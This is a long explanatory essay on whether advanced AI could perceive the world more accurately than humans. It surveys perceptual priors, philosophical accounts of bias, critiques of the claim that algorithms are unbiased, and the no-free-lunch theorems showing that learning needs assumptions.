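# Whether advanced AI would perceive the world more accurately than humans, and what an unbiased learner could be

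## What accuracy, bias and learning mean here

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems get information about the world from cameras, microphones, instruments and written records, and most of what they can do comes from learning on large collections of such material. Evolution shaped human eyes and ears for survival, and human thinking has habits and prejudices that psychologists have catalogued for decades. A human filter here means any feature of human senses or thinking that selects, compresses or distorts information about the world. People often reason that a machine has no such filters and would therefore see the world as it is, so a sufficiently advanced AI would perceive it more accurately than humans do.

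Whether the reasoning holds depends on what "accurate" and "bias" mean, and on whether anything could learn about the world without favouring some conclusions over others. Psychologists, statisticians, computer scientists and philosophers have each studied parts of this question, but they use the same words to mean different things.

### Perception as inference

Most people see a bump when they look at a flat picture of a disc shaded from light at the top to dark at the bottom. Upside down, the same disc looks like a dent. The shading alone doesn't determine the shape, because a bump lit from above and a dent lit from below send the same pattern of light to the eye. People see the bump because their vision works as if light came from overhead, as it usually does outdoors.

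Seriès and Seitz (2013), in *Learning what to expect (in visual perception)*, review a large body of work that treats all seeing in this way, as inference from ambiguous data. The idea goes back to the nineteenth-century physicist Hermann von Helmholtz, and its modern form uses Bayes' rule:

P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D)

H is a hypothesis about the scene and D is the data at the eye. P(H), the prior, is the probability of the hypothesis before the data arrive. P(D | H), the likelihood, measures how well the data fit the hypothesis. Suppose, with invented numbers, that bumps and dents are equally common and that light comes from above 90% of the time. A disc that is bright at the top then has a likelihood of 0.9 if it is a bump and 0.1 if it is a dent, so the rule gives a 90% probability of a bump. If the picture is turned upside down, the probability of a bump falls to 10%. The prior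 has more influence on the result when the data are poorer.

Experimenters can measure the real prior. Adams and Elder (2014), in *Effects of Specular Highlights on Perceived Surface Convexity*, showed people pairs of shaded shapes and rotated the shading in steps of 15 degrees. On average, "bump" answers peaked when the implied light was within about three degrees of directly overhead, though the peak was broad. People also called a shape convex more often when it alone had a glossy highlight (64% of the time) than when only its neighbour had one (46%). Geometry partly justifies this, because the rim of a deep hollow can block the light that would have made the highlight.

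A prior of this kind can raise average accuracy and still make certain errors inevitable. Seriès and Seitz describe a model of vision with a prior that favours still or slow-moving objects. The prior helps the model perform better on natural-looking scenes, but the model also reproduces many known motion illusions. Several days of practice with fast-moving stimuli reversed one of those illusions in participants, so experience can change at least some priors.

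The assumption that light comes from above also changes with the surroundings. In *The perception of shape from shading in a new light*, Proulx (2014) found that a lamp in the room influenced how people interpreted a shaded picture even when its light couldn't reach the picture. It is also unclear whether each person has only one such assumption. Seriès and Seitz cite strong correlations between people's lighting assumptions in different tasks. But in *Distinct processes of lighting priors for lightness and 3-D shape perception*, Kobayashi, Zavagno and Morikawa (2021) found that people assumed light came from well to the left when they judged shape and from almost straight above when they judged how light a surface was.

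The same ambiguity applies to a camera. Its sensor also records a flat pattern, and the program that reads it has to infer whether the pattern shows a bump or a dent.

### Four things "more accurate" can mean

Perceiving more accurately can mean detecting more signals, as an infrared camera does when it registers heat that no human eye can see. Detection also depends on how well the signals are used, as an experiment with map-makers shows. Surveyors at the Ordnance Survey, Britain's mapping agency, classify landscape features from pairs of aerial photographs that give an impression of depth. *Classification images for aerial images capture visual expertise for binocular disparity* (Skog, Meese and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which six of these surveyors and six novices sorted heavily blurred and scrambled images into hedges and ditches over 10,000 trials. All twelve answered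 "hedge" more often than "ditch", so the percentage of right answers would have mixed up what they could see with what they were inclined to answer. The study therefore used d′, a measure of sensitivity that separates the two and is zero for someone who cannot tell the cases apart. For depth from the paired images, d′ was about 0.27 for surveyors and 0.05 for novices. Both figures are low (0.3 corresponds to 56% correct) because the images were deliberately made very noisy. The groups did not differ on a standard test of stereo vision, so the surveyors' advantage came from making better use of the depth information their eyes supplied.

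The surveyors had also spent years looking at landscapes lit from the bottom of the page, because their photographs have north at the top and the British sun shines mostly from the south. They relied less than novices on the assumption that light comes from above, and some had come to assume that it comes from below. This evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from twelve people and a one-sided test that barely passed the usual significance threshold (p = 0.042).

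In a second sense, which philosophers and vision scientists call veridical, a perception is accurate when it preserves the structure of what it represents. A thermometer that always reads three degrees too high gets every temperature wrong, but it ranks days correctly from coldest to warmest and gets the differences between them right. Anyone who calls it veridical has to say which structure they mean.

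Accuracy can also mean better prediction, or better calibration, which is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. One can easily improve while the other gets worse. Suppose rain falls on 30 days out of 100 in a town, and a forecasting program gives a 30% chance of rain every day. The program is perfectly calibrated but nearly useless, since the best guess anyone can draw from it is "dry" every day, which is right on 70 days. Engineers then update it to give 60% before each of the 30 wet days and 40% before each of the 70 dry ones. A resident who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is above 50% now chooses correctly on all 100 days. But calibration is now poor, because rain followed every forecast of 60% and none of 40%. The update clearly helps the resident, but an insurer who sets premiums directly from the percentages would prefer the old version.

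### Data, hypotheses and a training target

A learning system is a program that engineers fit to data instead of writing out its behaviour rule by rule. What it learns depends on the data, the hypotheses it can express, and the training target, which is the quantity that training rewards or penalises.

Data alone don't determine what a system should predict for new inputs. Suppose a system has three examples, in which the inputs 1, 2 and 3 go with the outputs 2, 4 and 6. The rule y = 2x fits them exactly and predicts 8 for an input of 4. The rule y = 2x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) also fits them exactly, because the added term is zero at all three points, but it predicts 14. Something besides the examples has to decide between the two rules. Engineers can exclude the second by allowing only straight lines, but more often they leave both available and use a method that tends towards the simpler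 or smoother one.

The training target can change a system's prediction even when the data and hypotheses stay the same. Suppose five deliveries took 10, 10, 10, 10 and 60 minutes, and the system must predict a single number for all of them. The best prediction is the mean, 20 minutes, if training penalises the square of each error, and the median, 10 minutes, if it penalises just the size of each error. A customer might reasonably want either, and the delivery times don't determine which is better.

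Large systems follow the same pattern. A language model's data are mostly text, and its hypotheses are the patterns of word use that its adjustable numbers could produce. Its first training target is usually to predict the next word, and human approval is often a later target. In many other systems, the target is a label, a recorded answer such as a doctor's diagnosis that the system learns to reproduce.

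### Four kinds of bias

Bias, in every use below, is a systematic departure from a stated standard. The technical uses differ in the standard.

*Inductive bias* is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over another that fits its data equally well. The preference for y = 2x is an example, since it departs from the standard of treating all the rules that fit equally. Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, traces the concept to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who argued in 1980 that a learner without inductive bias could make no useful prediction about new cases. Mathematicians later turned his argument into proofs.

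*Statistical bias* is the difference between an estimator's average output and the true value. Suppose a person who weighs 70 kilograms uses a bathroom scale that shows 65 or 75, equally often. The scale has no statistical bias because its average reading is correct, but every reading is off by five kilograms. A scale that always shows 71 is biased, but its readings are always closer to the person's true weight. Statisticians sometimes deliberately accept a little bias to greatly reduce the scatter in their estimates.

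*Cognitive bias* is judgement that departs systematically from a norm of logic, probability or rational choice. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, the psychologists who founded its study, found, for instance, that people judge an event's probability by how easily examples come to mind. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has long countered that such shortcuts often do as well as more laborious methods in the settings where people use them.

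*Social bias* is a systematic difference in how people or groups are treated or described, judged against a norm of fairness. Most newspaper stories about biased AI concern this kind. A system without social bias can still have any of the other kinds. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (Waters and Honenberger, 2024) makes the same point about its own classification of biases, noting that how well a system does by one standard doesn't guarantee how well it does by other standards.

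### What the kinds have in common

Thomas Kelly, a philosopher at Princeton, proposed in a 2022 book that different kinds of bias share a common core. As Johnson quotes him, a bias is a "systematic departure from a [genuine] norm or standard of correctness". A referee who favours one team departs from the norm of impartiality, and a coin that lands heads too often departs from the standard of a fair coin. Because nobody blames the coin, Kelly separates a pejorative sense of the word from an innocent one. In many cases, he finds that the standard is one of symmetry, which requires treating cases the same way when they are alike in the respects that matter. An admissions office violates this standard if it treats equally qualified applicants differently because of their race, but not if it prefers better-qualified applicants.

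On this account, a biased process can have an unbiased result, and vice versa. A reviewer of the book in Public Discourse (2023) imagines a biased choice of one city that happens to mirror the population of the United States perfectly. His reverse case is a randomly generated ChatGPT description of his own work that was far too flattering.

*Bias*, a critical review of the same book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, argues that the definition is too broad. For example, a basketball referee who always mistakes one kind of foul for another, against both teams equally, departs from the rules systematically, but most people would call him incompetent, not biased. Kelly recognizes the difficulty in his own examples, such as a person who always mispronounces the same words. He replies that he is refining a loose everyday concept and doesn't claim to match every ordinary use of it.

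Another objection from that review matters more for machines. People once believed that the sun went round the earth, which was false but fitted the evidence they had. Kelly accepts a norm of truth, so for him systematic falsehood can count as bias. The reviewer holds that the only norm for belief is to fit the evidence, and so does not consider these people biased. A learning system trained on misleading records could likewise follow its data faithfully and end with a false picture of the world, and the two philosophers would disagree about whether to call it biased.

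Gabbrielle Johnson, of Claremont McKenna College, discusses Kelly's account alongside one that she and Louise Antony have defended. Johnson and Antony start from underdetermination, which means that limited evidence always fits more than one conclusion. They define a bias as any non-evidential assumption that systematically narrows the options, and it need not be bad. Johnson's main example is the assumption that light comes from above. She suggests that a deep-sea creature living with light from below would do well to assume the opposite.

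On this functional account, evaluators that work in very different ways can have the same bias. Johnson imagines four evaluators who each reject Mary's application to study mathematics. Mr. T has written books arguing that women are worse at abstract thought. Ms. O sincerely professes equality but finds Mary less suitable, for reasons she cannot give. A program called MatGPT has learned from records of past students who went on to succeed, most of them men. Dr. R looks only at test scores and takes care not to learn any applicant's gender. If women score lower because they have had less access to test preparation, Johnson argues, even Dr. R's method can count as biased, because the score then correlates with gender and can serve as a proxy for it (a measurable quantity that stands in for another). So showing that nobody gave a program a prejudice or a column for gender is not enough to show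 that it is free of social bias.

Johnson, who is a party to the debate, thinks that the two accounts converge. A donkey between two identical bales of hay must pick one or starve, and any systematic way of picking is a bias on both accounts. Kelly disagrees, and argues in *In Defense of Bias* (2025) that many central cases of bias do not involve underdetermination. An evaluator who ignores Mary's excellent grades, for example, goes against clear evidence. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, criticizes Kelly from the opposite side and doubts that "bias" has any innocent sense.

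We can take a practical rule from that dispute without settling it. In the published version of *AI biases as asymmetries* (2025), Waters and Honenberger advise anyone who calls a system biased to name the symmetry it breaks and explain whether breaking it is bad in that case. It might be bad because the system represents something wrongly, treats people unfairly, or departs from a valid ideal of reasoning. The word "unbiased" needs the same treatment. A vision program with no assumption about where light comes from would favor neither bumps nor dents. In the invented world where light comes from above nine times in ten, it could only guess which the shaded disc was, and it would be right half the time. A program that shared the human assumption that light comes from above would be right nine times in ten. We can't say which program is unbiased until someone names the standard.

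## The argument that machines escape human filters

The popular case for the accuracy of machines rarely names a standard either. Its full form has five steps:

1. Human perception and thought pass through filters.
2. These filters come from human evolution and biology.
3. Machines do not share that history.
4. So machines do not have the filters.
5. So a sufficiently advanced machine perceives the world more accurately than a human does.

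Its defenders mostly argue for parts of it, and they don't all reach the same conclusion.

### Who defends it

Nafees Malik, in *Reality, Humanity & AI* (2024), comes closest to making the whole argument. He starts from the philosopher Immanuel Kant, who held that people know reality only as their minds present it. Malik suggests that AI may not have the limits of human senses, brains and beliefs, or may have them in a different form, and so "may see a more authentic reality". One of his examples is DeepMind's AlphaZero, which started with only the rules of chess. After playing itself for four hours, it beat the champion chess program Stockfish 8, using strategies that Malik says people had not found in fifteen centuries.

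Former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger wrote *The Age of AI* (2021) with former Google head Eric Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher, a dean at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Gizmodo's *Thinking, As We Know It, May Cease to Exist* quotes their prediction that AI will detect "aspects of reality humans have not detected". In *The Challenge of Being Human in the Age of AI*, a Wall Street Journal article, they point to halicin, an antibiotic that MIT researchers discovered in 2020 with a program that modelled millions of compounds in days. They mostly claim that AI perceives differently from people, which is a weaker claim than that it perceives better. They also accept that biased input data lead to biased outcomes.

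Pedro Domingos, an emeritus professor of computer science at the University of Washington, applies the idea to social bias. In *We must stop militant liberals from politicizing artificial intelligence*, a 2020 op-ed in The Spectator, he describes algorithms as "mathematically incapable of bias". He argues that a learning algorithm is a complicated formula with no information about race, gender or class, and that it can no more be racist or sexist than the formula y = ax + b.

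Daniel Kahneman's version concerns judgement. In *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Behavioral Economics"* (2019), he recalls a novelist asking him how the robot in a planned love triangle would differ from the two people. He answered that it would be better at statistics, less attached to stories, more emotionally intelligent and wiser. By wisdom he means breadth of view, and he thinks a robot could surpass people once it has learned enough, because people are narrow and noisy thinkers. These were spoken remarks about the future, and he offered no evidence that the robot would be wise. He did cite evidence about noise, but it supports a more modest argument than the five steps.

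### Why any observer needs filters

Humans do have filters, such as the assumption that light comes from above. Evolution explains which filters people have, but not why they need any. Antony (2022), in *The Importance of Being Partial*, traces the need to underdetermination, which affects machines too, because any observer in one place at one time gets very little evidence. For example, if someone walks behind a van and someone in the same coat comes out on the other side, a program that tracks people through a single street camera has to assume that it is one person.

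The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman makes the much stronger claim that evolution hides reality from us altogether. If he is right, human perception is worse than most people think, but that alone wouldn't make a machine's perception good.

Biology is also only part of the explanation for prejudice. Antony draws on psychologists who have found that young children treat categories as if each had a hidden essence. Children are more likely to expect other members of Rosie's group to eat carrots if they hear that she "is a carrot-eater" than if they hear that she "eats carrots whenever she can". Adults readily agree that ticks carry Lyme disease because the property is striking and dangerous, even though only a tiny fraction of ticks carry it. The same habit produces prejudice when a few members of an unfamiliar religious or ethnic group do something shocking and people generalize to the whole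 group. The habit is inborn, but society supplies the examples, so a machine without the habit could still learn the prejudice from what that society has written.

### The human history in a machine

No machine has ancestors that had to find food and avoid predators, but people wrote the text, chose many of the labels and gave the approval that AI systems learn from. *ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution*, a later essay by Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher, describes generative AI as a distillation of human thought. Such a distillation seems unlikely to be free of the filters in human thought, and researchers have measured several human-like biases in language models.

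Malik cites language models as evidence, as well as AlphaZero. He notes that ChatGPT passed the US Medical Licensing Exam and that its successor, GPT-4, beat 90% of human candidates on the bar exam. But people wrote the questions and decided which answers were correct, so a high score is evidence that a system has absorbed human knowledge, not that it has learned anything beyond it.

AlphaZero fits the argument much better, because it learned without any human games. But chess is unusual in that its rules specify exactly what every move does and who has won, so the engineers could give the program a perfect copy of the game to practise in. Nobody has such rules for an economy or a human body.

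Human choices can also reach a machine before any learning begins, through the design of cameras and image formats. A commenter on statistician Andrew Gelman's blog points out that engineers spent decades tuning film, camera sensors and image formats to reproduce white skin well. The commenter argues that software that relies heavily on sharp edges could therefore have more trouble with some groups of faces, even after training on diverse pictures. This argument comes from a blog comment, not a study.

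### Lacking one distortion and lacking all of them

Even if engineers built a machine with no human filters, it could still be wrong in ways of its own. The pulse oximeter, a clip that estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood, has no evolved senses and no opinions about anyone, yet it systematically overestimates the oxygen of people with dark skin. Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher mention the device in their book to show that technology can be biased without AI, according to Marc Rotenberg's review, *Artificial Intelligence and Galileo's Telescope*, in Issues in Science and Technology.

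In 1996, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum divided the biases of computer systems into three categories, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science summarizes. Preexisting bias comes from social institutions and practices, technical bias from technical constraints, and emergent bias from the setting in which people use a system. Because of emergent bias, a program that works well in the hospital where engineers developed it may do badly in one with older patients. A machine free of all human prejudice could still have technical and emergent bias.

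Domingos accepts that data and data scientists can have biases, but he treats the algorithm as separate from both. Gelman replied that if x is biased, then ax + b is biased too (*Retired computer science professor argues that decisions are being made by algorithms*, Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science). Suppose a lender calculates a credit score by multiplying an applicant's recorded income by 0.01 and adding 300. If the records understate the income of people who earn tips by $5,000 each, their scores will be 50 points too low, even though the formula has no term for tips. Anyone who knew the size of the error could add the $5,000 back first, but Gelman notes that people rarely know how large such a bias is.

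Several of Gelman's readers noticed a further confusion, since "algorithm" can mean either the training procedure or the trained system. The training procedure contains nothing about gender. But a loan applicant deals only with the trained system, which contains numbers, such as a and b, that the procedure set to fit particular records. Those numbers can carry over any pattern in the records.

Gelman thinks Domingos is partly right. Whether a number is biased depends on the setting, and trying to remove bias can make things worse. Domingos complains that "debiasing" makes algorithms perform worse at their intended function, for instance when a lender rejects more qualified applicants so that equal numbers of men and women get credit cards. This does harm performance if the records are right about who is qualified. If the records are wrong, a system that matches them more closely can describe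 the applicants less accurately.

### Kant, Nagel and the view from nowhere

Malik uses Kant to suggest that machines might know what people can't. Rotenberg says that Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher use him similarly. But Kant's argument isn't specific to biological minds. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), he argued that experience requires both material that the senses receive in space and time and concepts, such as cause, that put the material in order. He left open whether other thinking beings have the same forms of perception as we do. He contrasted minds that must receive material with a divine intellect that would produce its objects by thinking of them. A robot has to receive its information through sensors, so on Kant's view it would know the world under conditions of its own, which might differ from ours.

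In another objection, Rotenberg recalls that Kant urged people to use their own understanding and distrusted "guardians" who impose their judgement on others. This is a good reason not to defer blindly to an opaque machine, but it isn't evidence of how accurately the machine perceives.

Thomas Nagel's account of objectivity is more encouraging for machines. His Tanner Lectures, *The Limits of Objectivity* (1980), describe objectivity as a method in which a person steps back from a view of the world and forms a new conception that includes both that view and its relation to the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* describes three steps in this process. People first realize that things cause their perceptions by acting on their bodies. Next they see that the same qualities affect other things and can exist when nobody perceives them, so their true nature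 need not resemble their appearance. Finally, they try to describe that nature independently of any perspective. For example, people first know heat as a warm feeling in the hand, then measure it by the expansion of mercury in a tube, and then explain it as the motion of molecules. Nagel calls the result the "view from nowhere".

New sensors alone don't make a view more objective in Nagel's sense. An infrared camera has a position, a range of wavelengths and a limited resolution, so it replaces one perspective with another. A machine would become more objective if it modelled its own sensors and corrected for their effects, as astronomers correct for the atmosphere's blurring of starlight. Nagel's account doesn't rule this out, but people have been doing the same for centuries, so human knowledge already extends well beyond what human senses detect. A fair comparison is therefore between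 machines and people who have instruments, mathematics and one another's criticism.

Nagel also thought an objective view would always be incomplete. In *A Passion for the Beyond* (London Review of Books), the philosopher Bernard Williams recalls Nagel's example of how scrambled eggs taste to a cockroach, which no outside description seems to capture. An earlier edition of the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article calls the prospects for a science with no perspective "fairly slim".

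Historians of science distinguish this ideal from a more modest one, often called mechanical objectivity, which requires a researcher to follow rules as exactly as a machine would. Computers easily meet the modest ideal, but a program that applies its rules identically to every case can still have bad rules. Some of the appeal of the five-step argument may come from confusing the two ideals.

### Antony's bias paradox

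Antony came to the subject through a dispute among feminist philosophers. From the 1980s, many of them argued that all knowledge depends on the knower's circumstances, and that the impartial observer of traditional philosophy was an impossible ideal. Antony noticed that this undermined their criticism of male bias, because if nobody can be impartial, it is hard to explain what is wrong with men being partial. She calls this the bias paradox. Anyone who says that every learning system needs biases, and then condemns some systems for having them, faces the same problem.

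Antony's solution begins by rejecting what she calls "Dragnet Objectivity", after a television detective who wanted only the facts. On this ideal, a good inquirer sticks strictly to the evidence and keeps out all emotion. Antony argues that people who achieved it would know less, for a reason the philosopher David Hume saw in the eighteenth century. We can't learn from experience that the future will resemble the past, because past experience is evidence about the future only if the resemblance already holds. In the twentieth century, W. V. O. Quine added that people and animals also can't generalize without an inborn sense of which things are similar.

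Antony argues that the same mental habits can produce good or bad biases, depending on the environment. Generalizing from what is noticeable works well for ticks but badly in a society shaped by injustice. She adds that even a true generalization can mislead. She says it is probably true that most women value family over career, but using this to explain why elite universities have few women scientists hides the conditions that make women choose between the two. A well-calibrated program could mislead in the same way if people treated its predictions as explanations.

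Antony reserves the word "objectivity" for not caring how an inquiry turns out. By this standard, tobacco companies, for example, should not fund research on the health effects of smoking. A program has no financial interest in the result, but a company that does can choose the program's data and training target. Her remedy is to prevent any group with a common interest from controlling inquiry, and removing the human observer does not achieve that.

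Kelly goes further than Antony by arguing, in *Bias, Knowledge, Skepticism, and Disagreement*, that biased people can sometimes know things even when their bias would have made them hold the same belief if it were false. He applies this to the sceptic who asks how we know that the world around us is real. Kelly concedes that we are biased against the sceptic's hypotheses, but holds that we can still know they are false. Berker doubts that the innocent sense of "bias" can support this reply. If Kelly is right, though, evidence that humans are biased is not enough to show that they lack knowledge.

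### Andrews on learning without theory

The philosopher Mel Andrews uses the term "theory-free ideal" for scientists' version of the hope for a learner without filters, in which machine learning, given enough data, would find the patterns in nature without human theories getting in the way. Andrews (2025) replies in *The Immortal Science of ML* that learning from examples always requires a prior conception of the subject. Even to count two sunrises as instances of the same event, a learner needs a concept of a sunrise. In machine learning, people bring in these conceptions when they define the problem, collect the data, design the model, train it and judge its results.

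Andrews shows how much biology went into AlphaFold 2, the DeepMind program that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and is often cited as proof that AI can reveal what people could not. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and the program receives that chain and similar chains from related proteins. If two distant positions tend to change together across these chains, they may touch when the protein folds. The program also receives the known shapes of a few similar proteins. Its training target puts substantial weight on the correct orientation of the parts and penalizes impossible bonds between them. Scientists judged its predictions against structures that other researchers had found by experiment.

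Andrews contrasts this with a popular way of studying which genes are active in individual cells. The data can have hundreds of thousands of dimensions, so researchers use a series of programs to reduce them to a flat, coloured picture, then look for clusters of similar cells. Supporters say the method is free of human bias and existing hypotheses. In 2021, the computational biologists Tara Chari and Lior Pachter tested it on a shape whose structure they knew. The resulting picture hid that structure and showed groupings that did not exist. Researchers who used the method still relied on assumptions about which distances mattered, but these were built into the software, where few people checked them.

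Two cases can't establish how often theory helps, and Andrews uses "theory" very broadly. Other philosophers, including Sanja Srećković and her colleagues, call machine learning "theory-agnostic" in a narrower sense, because its users don't have to assume anything about the mechanism that produces the data. Both claims can be true, as with AlphaZero, which needed the rules of chess but no human theory of good play. Andrews's argument rules out a learner with no assumptions, but not one with fewer human assumptions than a person has.

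Values are harder to keep out of algorithms than Domingos suggests. Johnson argues in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* that values influence a program's design, which some people treat as neutral even while admitting that they influence the data and the use of the results. When the evidence doesn't settle which conclusion to draw, designers still have to decide how the program will choose, and some of those decisions depend on what they value.

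### The comparative version

The best way to repair the argument is to drop the claim that machines have no filters and compare machines with people on particular tasks. A biased machine can still be more accurate than people if it has better sensors, more memory and less noise, and if its errors are easier to measure and correct.

In research that Kahneman cites about noise, researchers asked clinicians to make many predictions, then built a simple equation to predict each clinician's judgements, not the outcomes. The equation still predicted the outcomes better than the clinician did, because it reproduced the clinician's usual way of weighing the facts without the day-to-day variation. Suppose a clinician's estimates are 3 points too high on average and vary around that average with a standard deviation of 4. The mean squared error is 3² + 4² = 25. An equation with the same average and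 no variation has a mean squared error of 3² = 9, so it is much more accurate even though its statistical bias is the same.

Kahneman concludes that people should replace human judgement with algorithms whenever possible, even when the algorithms are not very good. This advice fails when an algorithm is too biased. By the same arithmetic, a perfectly consistent equation that is always 6 points too high has an error of 36, which is worse than the clinician's. People can also reduce noise without a machine by averaging several independent judgements, though this takes more work.

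Machines can share what they learn more easily than people can. In Marginal Revolution's *Erik Brynjolfsson interviews Daniel Kahneman* (2018), Kahneman says that what one robot learns, all of them learn, and gives self-driving cars as an example. But if every car runs the same software, all of them can make the same mistake on the same kind of road, whereas the mistakes of separate human drivers partly cancel out.

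Memory and speed matter most when there is too much evidence for people to examine. The search that found halicin is one example. Another, from Malik, is the 44,000-person trial of the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine, where AI helped separate meaningful signals from noise. In both cases, people had chosen what to measure and what would count as success.

Errors in a program are often easier to study than errors in a person. An auditor can give a lending program 10,000 applications, change only the applicant's gender, and run them again. A loan officer would notice the repetition and might judge the same application differently at another time of day. But this test finds only the errors that the auditor thought to look for. It would not reveal that the income records leave out tips, because the program would give both versions of each application the same wrong score. To find that error, the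 auditor would have to compare the records with what the applicants actually earned.

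## Proofs that learning needs assumptions

Task-by-task comparisons of machines and people don't settle whether a future machine could learn from evidence alone, without any assumptions. Philosophers have doubted this since the eighteenth century, and computer scientists have proved several versions of the claim that it is impossible.

### Hume and Goodman on induction

Hume argued that experience can't show that the future will resemble the past. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) presents this as half of a two-part argument, the other half being that logic can't show it either. We expect bread to nourish us tomorrow because it always has, but it could turn poisonous overnight without any contradiction.

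In the 1950s the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that even "the future will resemble the past" is too vague to be useful. Every emerald that anyone has examined is green. Now define "grue" to mean green if first examined before the year 2100, and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is also grue. A learner that projects "green" expects emeralds first examined in 2100 to be green, a learner that projects "grue" expects them to be blue, and both are assuming that the future will resemble the past. The definition of "grue" mentions a date, but people who grew up with "grue" and its mirror image "bleen" (blue if first examined before 2100, green otherwise) would also need a date to define our word "green". *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) concludes that we choose the respects in which we expect the future to resemble the past before we do any induction, and that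 induction can't justify the choice. Machines face the same difficulty. For example, a neural network can predict planetary orbits well without having learned the law behind them.

### Mitchell's unbiased learner

A small example illustrates Tom Mitchell's 1980 argument about learners without inductive bias. Suppose a program must learn which dishes a child likes, and it knows only whether each dish is hot, salty and crunchy. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, 110 is a dish that is hot and salty but not crunchy. There are 2³ = 8 kinds of dish. The child may like or dislike each kind, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible tastes, which computer scientists call concepts.

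The child likes 111 and 110, and dislikes 011, 000 and 101. A program with no inductive bias must keep every concept that fits these five facts. Three kinds of dish are untried (100, 010 and 001), so 2³ = 8 concepts remain. The child likes 100 in exactly four of them. The same even split holds for 010 and 001, so the program has no basis for predicting whether the child likes any of these three dishes.

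More data of this kind wouldn't help. After seven kinds of dish, two concepts would remain, and they would classify the eighth differently. With 30 attributes there are more than a billion kinds of dish, and a program that had learned the child's reaction to a million of them would still be unable to predict the child's reaction to any of the rest.

Now suppose the program can consider only conjunctions, which are rules that require some attributes, forbid others and ignore the rest. Three options for each of three attributes give 27 rules, and the rule that the child likes nothing makes 28. Since the child likes both 111 and 110, the rule can't forbid anything, and it can't require crunchiness. "Hot" alone fails because she dislikes 101, "salty" alone fails because she dislikes 011, and a rule with no requirements fails on all three dishes she dislikes. Only "hot and salty" fits all five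 dishes she has tried, and it predicts that she will dislike the three she hasn't.

The restriction made that prediction possible, but nothing in the data supports the restriction. The rule "hot, and either salty or soft" fits the same five dishes and isn't a conjunction. If that is the child's real taste, she will enjoy a bowl of hot unsalted porridge (100), and the program will have been wrong without indicating any uncertainty. More dishes could show that no conjunction fits, but the program could never state the right rule, because it can only state conjunctions.

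### Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem

Mitchell's example shows that a learner without bias cannot generalize beyond the examples it has seen. The computer scientist David Wolpert went further in the 1990s and argued that a learner with a bias does no better when its performance is averaged over every possible problem.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate this with someone who tries to predict, on each of three mornings, whether the oatmeal will be tasty. There are eight possible histories. A person who always predicts "tasty" makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. Every other rule for predicting from the earlier mornings makes the same tally of mistakes, including the rule that predicts the opposite of whatever happened the day before. If all eight histories count equally, every rule is wrong half the time.

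Wolpert's theorem extends this to classification in general. When there are two possible labels, every learning method's expected error on objects outside its training data averages one half over all possible problems, with each problem weighted equally.

A simple version needs only counting, as Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, show. Suppose there are n possible inputs and k possible outputs, and the learner has seen the right output for m of the inputs. Then:

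- k^(n−m) functions fit everything the learner has seen;
- for any unseen input, exactly k^(n−m−1) of those functions give each possible output.

For the child's dishes, n = 8, k = 2 and m = 5, which gives the eight surviving concepts and the split of four to four. A method that depends only on the training data must make the same prediction whichever of the eight is true, so it can't be right in all eight cases.

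The theorem has a strange consequence for cross-validation, the standard practice of testing several methods on data held back from training and keeping the one that does best. On Wolpert's average, this does no better than keeping the one that does worst.

### Replies to the theorem

Most critics have objected to averaging over all possible problems with equal weight. This amounts to assuming that each unseen label is a fair coin toss, whatever the learner has already seen. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that learning is impossible in such a world, so it is unsurprising that all methods perform equally well there.

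Wolpert anticipated the objection. Other ways of weighting problems would favour some methods, but he showed that as many weightings favour method A over method B as favour B over A, so anyone who prefers A has to justify a weighting that favours it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this argument still assumes equal weighting, now of the weightings themselves. They also doubt that it is meaningful to say that the universe generates learning problems with certain probabilities. They think Wolpert has to justify his average and hasn't.

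I don't think this rescues the unbiased learner, and neither do they, because a weaker result holds without taking any average. For any method that takes only data as input, there is some problem on which it does badly and another method does well. A standard textbook by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David proves one version. If a learner sees examples of no more than half the possible objects, there is a problem on which its expected error is at least a quarter, although some other learner would make no errors.

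Sterkenburg and Grünwald's own proposal is to stop treating learning methods as if they took only data. Many standard methods have a second input, the model, which is the set of rules that the method may choose from. The simplest such method picks whichever rule in the set makes the fewest mistakes on the training examples. If the set has N rules and there are n examples, the chosen rule's expected error exceeds that of the best rule in the set by at most

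√(ln N / 2n)

Suppose that each dish has 20 attributes and the program sees 10,000 dishes. There are about 3.5 billion conjunctions, so the formula gives 0.033. This means that, on average, the program's rule will be wrong at most 3.3 percentage points more often than the best conjunction. If the program may use every possible concept, N is 2 to the power of 1,048,576 and the formula gives about 6. Two error rates can't differ by more than 1, so this limit would hold whatever rule the program chose.

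The guarantee assumes that the training examples and the later cases come independently from the same source. It also doesn't ensure that the best conjunction predicts well. But it does give a reason to pick the rule with the fewest mistakes rather than the one with the most, since by the same mathematics the latter method approaches the worst rule in the set. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) similarly concludes that a more flexible method, which weighs a rule's fit against the complexity of the set it comes from, has a guarantee only relative to a restrictive choice made beforehand.

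Engineers can use data to make part of the choice between biases. Suppose they train 1,000 different methods on half of 10,000 examples and use the other half to pick a winner. Another bound that Sterkenburg and Grünwald give implies that the winner's expected error is at most 2.6 percentage points above that of the best of the thousand. So using data to choose between many biases adds little error, as long as somebody has supplied a list that includes a good one.

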